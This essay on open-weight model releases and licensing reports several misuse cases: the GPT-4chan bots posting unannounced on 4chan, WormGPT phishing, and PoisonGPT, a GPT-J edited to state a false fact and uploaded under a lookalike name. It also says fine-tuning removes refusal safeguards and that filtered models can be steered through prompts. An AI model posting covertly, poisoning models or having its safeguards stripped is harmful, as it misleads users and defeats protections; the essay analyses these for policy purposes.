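In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned GPT-J on more than three years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racist abuse. He called the result GPT-4chan and used it to run bots on the same board without disclosing that they were bots. By his account they posted about 15,000 messages in a day. He also put the model on Hugging Face, which soon disabled the downloads. Many AI researchers condemned the experiment. The documented harm is that people unknowingly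 argued with an abusive machine. The board was already full of such abuse, so the bots mostly added more of the same, but the same method would have done more damage on a forum for, say, teenagers.

WormGPT was a commercial chatbot for criminals. The security company SlashNext described it in July 2023 and reported that it ran on GPT-J. Its seller advertised it on a hacking forum as having no ethical limits and being trained partly on data about malware. SlashNext tested it on one task, writing an email that pressed an employee to pay a fake invoice, and found the result alarmingly persuasive. The test showed what the service could do but did not identify anyone who lost money, and the seller had a financial interest in making the claims about malware. The seller shut the service down in August 2023, after heavy press coverage.

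Later services kept the WormGPT name but used other models. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two of them and found that one used Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the other used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. By then GPT-J was four years old and of little use to people selling such services. xAI ran Grok on its own servers, and this had not kept the model out of a criminal product either, though xAI could cut the seller off.

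PoisonGPT, also from July 2023, was a warning by Mithril Security, a French company. Mithril used ROME, Meng and colleagues' editing method, to make GPT-J give a false answer about who first walked on the moon while behaving normally on almost everything else. It then uploaded the model under a name one letter away from EleutherAI's. Here the possible victim is the person who downloads the model, and the remedy is a reliable way to check where a file came from. Mithril was developing a product for that purpose, which gave it a reason to dramatize the problem, but the demonstration was sound and did no known harm.

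None of this comes close to the flood of undetectable propaganda that people feared in 2019. But this record is weak evidence of safety, since a competent propagandist would not disclose which model wrote the posts. The clearest harm from open models has come from image generators. According to *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the Internet Watch Foundation has found that offenders prefer open models for making sexual abuse images of children because they can run them offline, where nobody moderates or detects the output. Offenders have that advantage only because the weights are public, so releasing the weights clearly adds risk.

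### EleutherAI's limits and Connor Leahy

EleutherAI never argued that developers should publish everything. It had ruled out releasing a model of unprecedented size. In February 2022, Black and colleagues warned that their argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release" and told other developers to think carefully about what to release, how and when. Leahy has said that the group also kept two discoveries about capabilities quiet for a time. One, which the group later published, was that a model reasons better when a prompt makes it write out its steps.

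In 2019 Leahy tried to replicate the full GPT-2, which OpenAI was still withholding, and announced that he would publish the result. He invited people to change his mind, and they persuaded him not to release it. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) reports that the copy was also much worse than he had thought. It had a perplexity of 109.47 on LAMBADA, against 8.63 for OpenAI's model (higher perplexity means worse text prediction). He doubted that his copy was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2, which was already public, but he withheld it because somebody might use it as a shortcut to a better model and because releasing it would have undermined his appeal for caution.

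Others drew the opposite conclusion that year. *OpenGPT-2* describes a replication by two master's students with no experience of language modeling. They published their weights, reasoning that if they could do it, many others could too, and that such models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text. EleutherAI, with Leahy among its leaders, made nearly the same argument two years later.

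After releasing GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, Leahy founded Conjecture, a safety company that keeps its research private by default. He has denied that this was a deep change in his beliefs, and his statements from 2022 mostly support this. He told the Open Source Initiative that releasing these particular models did more good than harm, that people might use them for spam or for something he had not thought of, and that sooner or later someone would build a system too dangerous to publish. He compared the optimists' case to the case for electricity, which people had also feared, but said it did not extend to nuclear weapons. In another interview that year, he said that releasing GPT-J might have been a mistake but that he did not think so, partly because of the work on editing facts.

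Since then he has campaigned against the most advanced AI. He led Conjecture until 2026, and he was the guest on Modern CTO's *Episode 960*, a podcast that discusses whether banning superintelligence outright would be the safest path. Such a ban would cover closed laboratories as well as open ones, and it implies very little about a model with six billion parameters.

### When the models are no longer weak

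EleutherAI's defense depended on its models being well behind the best. GPT-NeoX-20B came out about 20 months after GPT-3 and was still worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only about six months behind the closed ones. It argues that six months would give the leading companies some time to prepare for an open model that tried to seize power by itself, and that misuse by humans is more troubling.

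For models this capable, the claim about the worst 1% may not hold. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* considers open models that could significantly help amateurs cause mass deaths, and estimates that releasing them would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most outcomes would be far less deadly than this average, and a few would be far worse. The most dangerous actors here include people who could not train a model themselves, so in the example above the published model would be responsible for most of the harm. According to the same essay, open models also help safety research and public awareness, and these benefits could outweigh even this many deaths if they made a takeover by AI less likely. This keeps EleutherAI's original argument but applies it to models with much greater expected harm.

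Criminals may also use open models for hacking, and Astral Codex Ten notes that AI can already hack effectively. The marginal risk is hard to estimate because an attacker without an open model might be able to buy illicitly resold access to a closed one. Some attackers would probably do so, but others might find the access too expensive or lose it when the company closed the account.

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before publishing it, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that users can get around such safeguards by fine-tuning the model. EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tried to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, describes how they filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data and then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters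 from scratch. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents and a small language model to select which of those to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and did about as well as unfiltered ones on everything else the team tested. The team then fine-tuned the models on the missing material, as an attacker might. The protection lasted for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as existing methods applied after training. An attacker can remove a model's habit of refusing with fairly little training, but has to teach a filtered model the missing knowledge.

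The method's main limit is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when the team put it into the prompt. An attacker who has the right documents, or connects the model to a search engine that finds them, can therefore get around much of the protection. The experiments also covered only one kind of threat, used test questions as a stand-in for real weapons work, and involved models hundreds of times smaller than the largest ones. Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. A developer can leave specialized biology out of the training data, but a model that writes good English can write a convincing fake invoice, and no filter will remove that ability without ruining the model.

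## Use restrictions and later license choices

Google had already released a language model, BERT, under Apache 2.0 in 2018. Cloudsmith's *Top 10 Most Popular LLM Models on Hugging Face* lists 40.1 million downloads of BERT's basic version in one month. But BERT fills in missing words, and developers mostly fine-tune it for tasks such as sorting documents. EleutherAI used the license for GPT-3-style models at or near the largest size anyone could download at the time, so businesses could build them into commercial products.

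Biderman told the Senate forum that GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B were each the world's largest open source language model when they came out. The claim about GPT-J leaves out the larger Megatron model that Black and colleagues could not get working.

The next large open project chose different license terms, even though its contributors included Biderman and other EleutherAI members. This suggests that the GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B releases had not set a norm.

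### The BLOOM license

In 2022 BigScience, a research collaboration coordinated by Hugging Face, released BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. It had written BLOOM's license with the RAIL Initiative, a volunteer group that has promoted Responsible AI Licenses since 2019. The license is dated May 19, three months after the release of GPT-NeoX-20B. BigScience (2022) explains in the license's opening paragraph that the resources used to develop the model had been under Apache 2.0, but that it changed the conditions for the model itself to promote responsible use as well as open access.

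Much of BLOOM's license still follows Apache 2.0, including the copyright and patent licenses and the requirements to keep notices and mark changes. Anyone may sell BLOOM or charge for access to it.

The main difference is an attachment that lists 13 forbidden uses. Some, such as exploiting minors, are already crimes, but others are lawful in many places. Users may not use the model to give medical advice, interpret medical results, predict whether a person will commit a crime, or make fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights. They also may not publish the model's text without disclosing that a machine wrote it.

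These restrictions also bind people who never deal with BigScience. Anyone who distributes BLOOM or a derivative model must include the restrictions in their own terms as an "enforceable provision", but may otherwise choose those terms. BigScience's definition of distribution includes running the model as an online service. The rule resembles copyleft, the requirement in some software licenses that modified versions carry the same terms.

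The definition of a derivative is also broad. It covers fine-tuned versions and any new model trained on BLOOM's output to perform similarly, even if it contains none of BLOOM's weights. The source code is exempt. According to RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, the code had already been released under standard open-source terms.

In another clause, BigScience reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely and requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. These terms make sense for an online service, but BigScience has no obvious way to disable a downloaded copy of the model, and a scientist repeating an experiment needs the old version.

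Some people wondered whether the new license counted as open. The RAIL Initiative therefore introduced the name OpenRAIL for licenses that allow free use and redistribution as long as the restrictions stay attached. BigScience published a general version for any model, and the image generator Stable Diffusion adopted a modified version in August 2022.

### One derivative under two licenses

Suppose a firm fine-tunes a model to chat like a parent and publishes it. The owner of a quiet parenting forum then runs the model under invented names to make the forum look busy, in a country where no law requires bots to identify themselves. Nobody has violated Apache 2.0 if the firm started from GPT-J, but if it started from BLOOM, the forum owner has broken BLOOM's license, which requires users to disclose that text is machine-written.

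| Who might act | Starting from GPT-J | Starting from BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer, against the forum owner | No claim under the license | Copyright infringement, if copyright covers weights; breach of contract, if the owner agreed to the terms |
| Original developer, against the firm | Only if the firm dropped the license text or notices | A claim if the firm left the restrictions out of its terms; unclear if it included them but never enforced them |
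| Firm, against the forum owner | Only under terms the firm chose to add | Breach of the firm's terms, which had to include the restrictions |
| Forum member, against the owner | Only under other laws | The same, plus an uncertain claim to enforce the license as an outsider |

The unclear entries come largely from *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, a reading of the license by a lawyer, Mitchell. He points out that the license requires the restrictions to be enforceable but does not specify who may enforce them. It also tells distributors to "require" their users to comply, which could mean warning violators, threatening to sue them or actually suing. Mitchell could argue it either way. He finds it just as uncertain whether a victim could sue, and compares the question to a lawsuit against the television maker Vizio, in which a software charity that had bought the company's TVs tried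 to enforce a license between other parties.

BLOOM's license has a further problem. It names the licensor as "the participants of BigScience", so a court would first have to decide which of them owned anything in the model. The argument that weights have no copyright is also much more damaging here than for Apache 2.0, since it would leave BigScience relying on a contract that the forum owner may never have accepted.

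A complaint to the website that hosts the model may work faster than a lawsuit. Critical Science Reading Group's *Responsible AI licenses (RAIL)* (2025) advises developers to contact the user first, then the platform, and to go to court last. But a platform does not need a RAIL license to act. Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, whose base model was under Apache 2.0.

### For and against restricting use

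Danish Contractor and colleagues argued for licenses that restrict how AI is used in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020). Many organizations had published ethical guidelines for AI, but nobody could enforce them. They argued that a license could turn those guidelines into legal duties, and that developers could set limits based on what they knew about their own systems.

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a translation program that often gets words wrong, which might be fine for a tourist but dangerous for a medical record. Legislators write general rules slowly, while the program's developer already knows about the errors. The paper also argues that developers without lawyers had to either release a model with no restrictions or not release it at all. On this view, a ready-made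 restrictive license might lead to more releases.

The RAIL Initiative admits that enforcement is up to each licensor. Its *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* argues that the restrictions deter misuse even when nobody enforces them, because somebody could. Mitchell agrees that a credible threat can deter people whom the licensor can find and who have something to lose. A bank or a hospital probably fits that description, but the anonymous seller of WormGPT does not, so the license has the least effect on the people its drafters most want to stop.

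Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, opposes any restriction on what people use software for. In the reading group's summary, he argues that bans on illegal uses are unnecessary, and that governments and powerful companies will ignore bans on uses that are legal but harmful. He also notes that people disagree about ethics, and would reject a ban on military use because he does not condemn fighting back against an aggressor. For similar reasons, the Open Source Definition, the Open Source Initiative's test for software licenses, does not allow licenses to exclude fields of use, so OpenRAIL licenses fail it even if their restrictions are reasonable.

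The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman also founded, went further in April 2026 and called RAIL licenses unethical. According to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, the foundation complained that the licenses do not require developers to provide the training data and source code that users need to control a model. Apache 2.0 doesn't require this either, and EleutherAI published its data and code by choice.

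Biderman told the Senate forum that acceptable use has no single definition because it depends on context that a developer cannot know in advance. She wanted developers to publish a model's limitations and biases so that each user could judge whether it suited the task. BLOOM's ban on medical advice supports her argument. As written, the ban covers both an unsupervised chatbot that diagnoses cancer and a doctor who asks the model to explain a test result in plain language and then checks every word.

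Her argument is weaker for harassment or the exploitation of children, which are unacceptable in any context. But these uses are often already illegal, so the license adds little except that the licensor may also be able to sue. Its restrictions have the most effect on lawful uses, whose acceptability depends more on context.

The RAIL Initiative answers that anyone with a harmless but forbidden use can ask the licensor for an exception. A company could handle such requests, but a BLOOM user would first have to work out who can speak for BigScience's participants.

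### What later developers chose

Meta released OPT in May 2022 under its own license, which allowed only research use. Tarkowski, in *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, noted that Meta did not call the release open. Meta's first LLaMA model, released in February 2023, was also limited to non-commercial research. Llama 2's license, released that July, permitted commercial use but prohibited certain uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate license. Very few companies are that large, and most of them compete with Meta.

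Stable Diffusion moved from a restrictive license to an open-source one and back again, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek attached use restrictions to its V3 model but released its reasoning model R1 under the MIT License in January 2025. The paper's explanation is that developers think about misuse but hesitate over clauses that nobody has standardized or tested in court.

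On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) calls them OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Both are released under the Apache 2.0 license, although the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also refers users to a separate usage policy.

OpenAI had worried in 2020 that it could not control a model after publishing it. Before its 2025 release, it tried to estimate how much harm publication could cause. Its staff fine-tuned the larger model on biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might, and tested the resulting versions, which no longer refused dangerous requests. These versions did not reach the level that OpenAI classes as high capability, and this result informed its decision to publish. Such a test covers misuse by people who would ignore a license, but it cannot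 rule out that someone will later find a better way to train the model for harm.

Google made a similar change on April 2, 2026, when its *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the first Gemma models under Apache 2.0, with up to 31 billion parameters. Earlier Gemma models came with a policy that prohibited uses such as promoting hatred and harassment. Google said that developers wanted clarity and should not have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". Despite the older terms, people had already downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times.

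Chinese developers have chosen different license terms. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models under open-source licenses without use restrictions. Moonshot AI added a clause to the MIT License for Kimi K2 in July 2025. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the clause requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently.

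A year later Moonshot replaced this with a stricter license for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Companies with more than $20 million in yearly revenue now need a separate agreement to resell the model as a cloud service. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Unlike BigScience's restrictions, which were meant to prevent harm, these terms protect Moonshot's income, and they do not prohibit running Kimi K3 privately to generate spam.

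### What license counts can show

Hugging Face lets developers tag each model with a license, so models are easy to count by license. McDuff and colleagues (2024) found 174,163 models with a license in January 2024. Apache 2.0 accounted for 38.1%, RAIL licenses for 24.0% and MIT for 17.5%. The reading group counted again on June 12, 2025. The table shows the 2024 percentages as approximate model counts, except for RAIL, where it uses the count given in the paper.

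| License | January 2024 | June 12, 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | 66,400 | 288,171 | 4.3 times |
| MIT | 30,500 | 105,358 | 3.5 times |
| RAIL licenses | 41,700 | 77,022 | 1.8 times |

There were 1.6 Apache models for every RAIL model at the first count and 3.7 at the second. Among models added in between, the ratio was about six to one. The June RAIL figure is the total for six OpenRAIL license tags. It leaves out models under Meta's Llama terms, which also restrict use, so it understates the number of models with restrictions.

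In the most recent count, from May 2026, RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) scanned about 2.9 million models and found that Apache 2.0 was still the most common license, with about 2.5 times as many models as MIT. OpenRAIL licenses came next. More than two thirds of licensed models had a license approved by the Open Source Initiative, but almost 70% of all models had no license.

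Apache's lead is hard to credit to EleutherAI because the timing does not fit. RAIL licenses grew from 1% of licensed models in September 2022, seven months after the release of GPT-NeoX-20B, to 24% by January 2024. Use restrictions thus spread fastest while EleutherAI's releases were still recent. Apache pulled further ahead only after that, when companies much larger than EleutherAI were publishing models under it.

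The totals also reflect a few popular base models more than thousands of separate decisions. Anyone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion must pass on its restrictions, and the license written for it accounts for 28,613 of the RAIL models in the June 2025 count. Likewise, people who fine-tune an Apache model often keep its license. Some license tags are also wrong. RedMonk mentions models built with Llama that their developers labeled Apache, which Meta's terms do not allow.

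Downloads would be a better measure of influence than the number of models. By that measure, RAIL licenses ranked fourth in January 2024, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

These counts don't show why a developer chose a license. Apache 2.0 was a standard software license long before GPT-J, and a company's lawyers would already have known it. Google's announcement of Gemma 4 cites the company's history with open-source projects such as Android and Kubernetes. Neither Google nor OpenAI mentions EleutherAI. EleutherAI showed that a small group could release a GPT-3-style model on these terms, and that may have influenced other developers. Evidence of that influence would have to come from those developers.

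### Rules that depend on the license

The choice of license now affects whether a developer may call a model open source and which legal duties apply to it. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a definition of open-source AI. According to McDuff and colleagues (2025), the definition requires that people be free to use, study, change and share the system for any purpose. It also requires the developer to release the weights, the training and evaluation code, and the training data where possible.

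BLOOM does not meet the 2024 definition because of its use restrictions, regardless of what else BigScience published. Most models under Apache 2.0 or MIT don't meet it either, because their developers keep the data or the training code private. OpenAI released gpt-oss under a license as permissive as GPT-NeoX-20B's, but describes its training data only in general terms. EleutherAI had published the training code and the Pile, so its release came much closer to the definition than most later releases under the same license.

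The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of some open models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and from giving information to companies that build on those models. The exemption applies only if the license allows people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It does not apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, mostly the largest ones.

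The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 interpret this narrowly. A license does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it imposes extra conditions above a certain number of users. Apache 2.0 meets the requirement, but OPT's research license and Llama 2's license, with its limit of 700 million users, do not. RAIL licenses are harder to classify because they allow anyone to use the model commercially but forbid particular purposes.

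The Linux Foundation has written OpenMDW, a permissive license specifically for models, partly with the Act in mind. *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge* (White, 2025) explains that the license covers weights, code, data and documentation in one text, grants rights under database and trade secret law as well as copyright and patent law, and puts no conditions on the model's output. White works for the foundation and is promoting its product, but the license does address the poor fit between software licenses and weights.

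The EU AI Act requires developers who release a new general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of the training content. These requirements apply under any license, including Apache 2.0.
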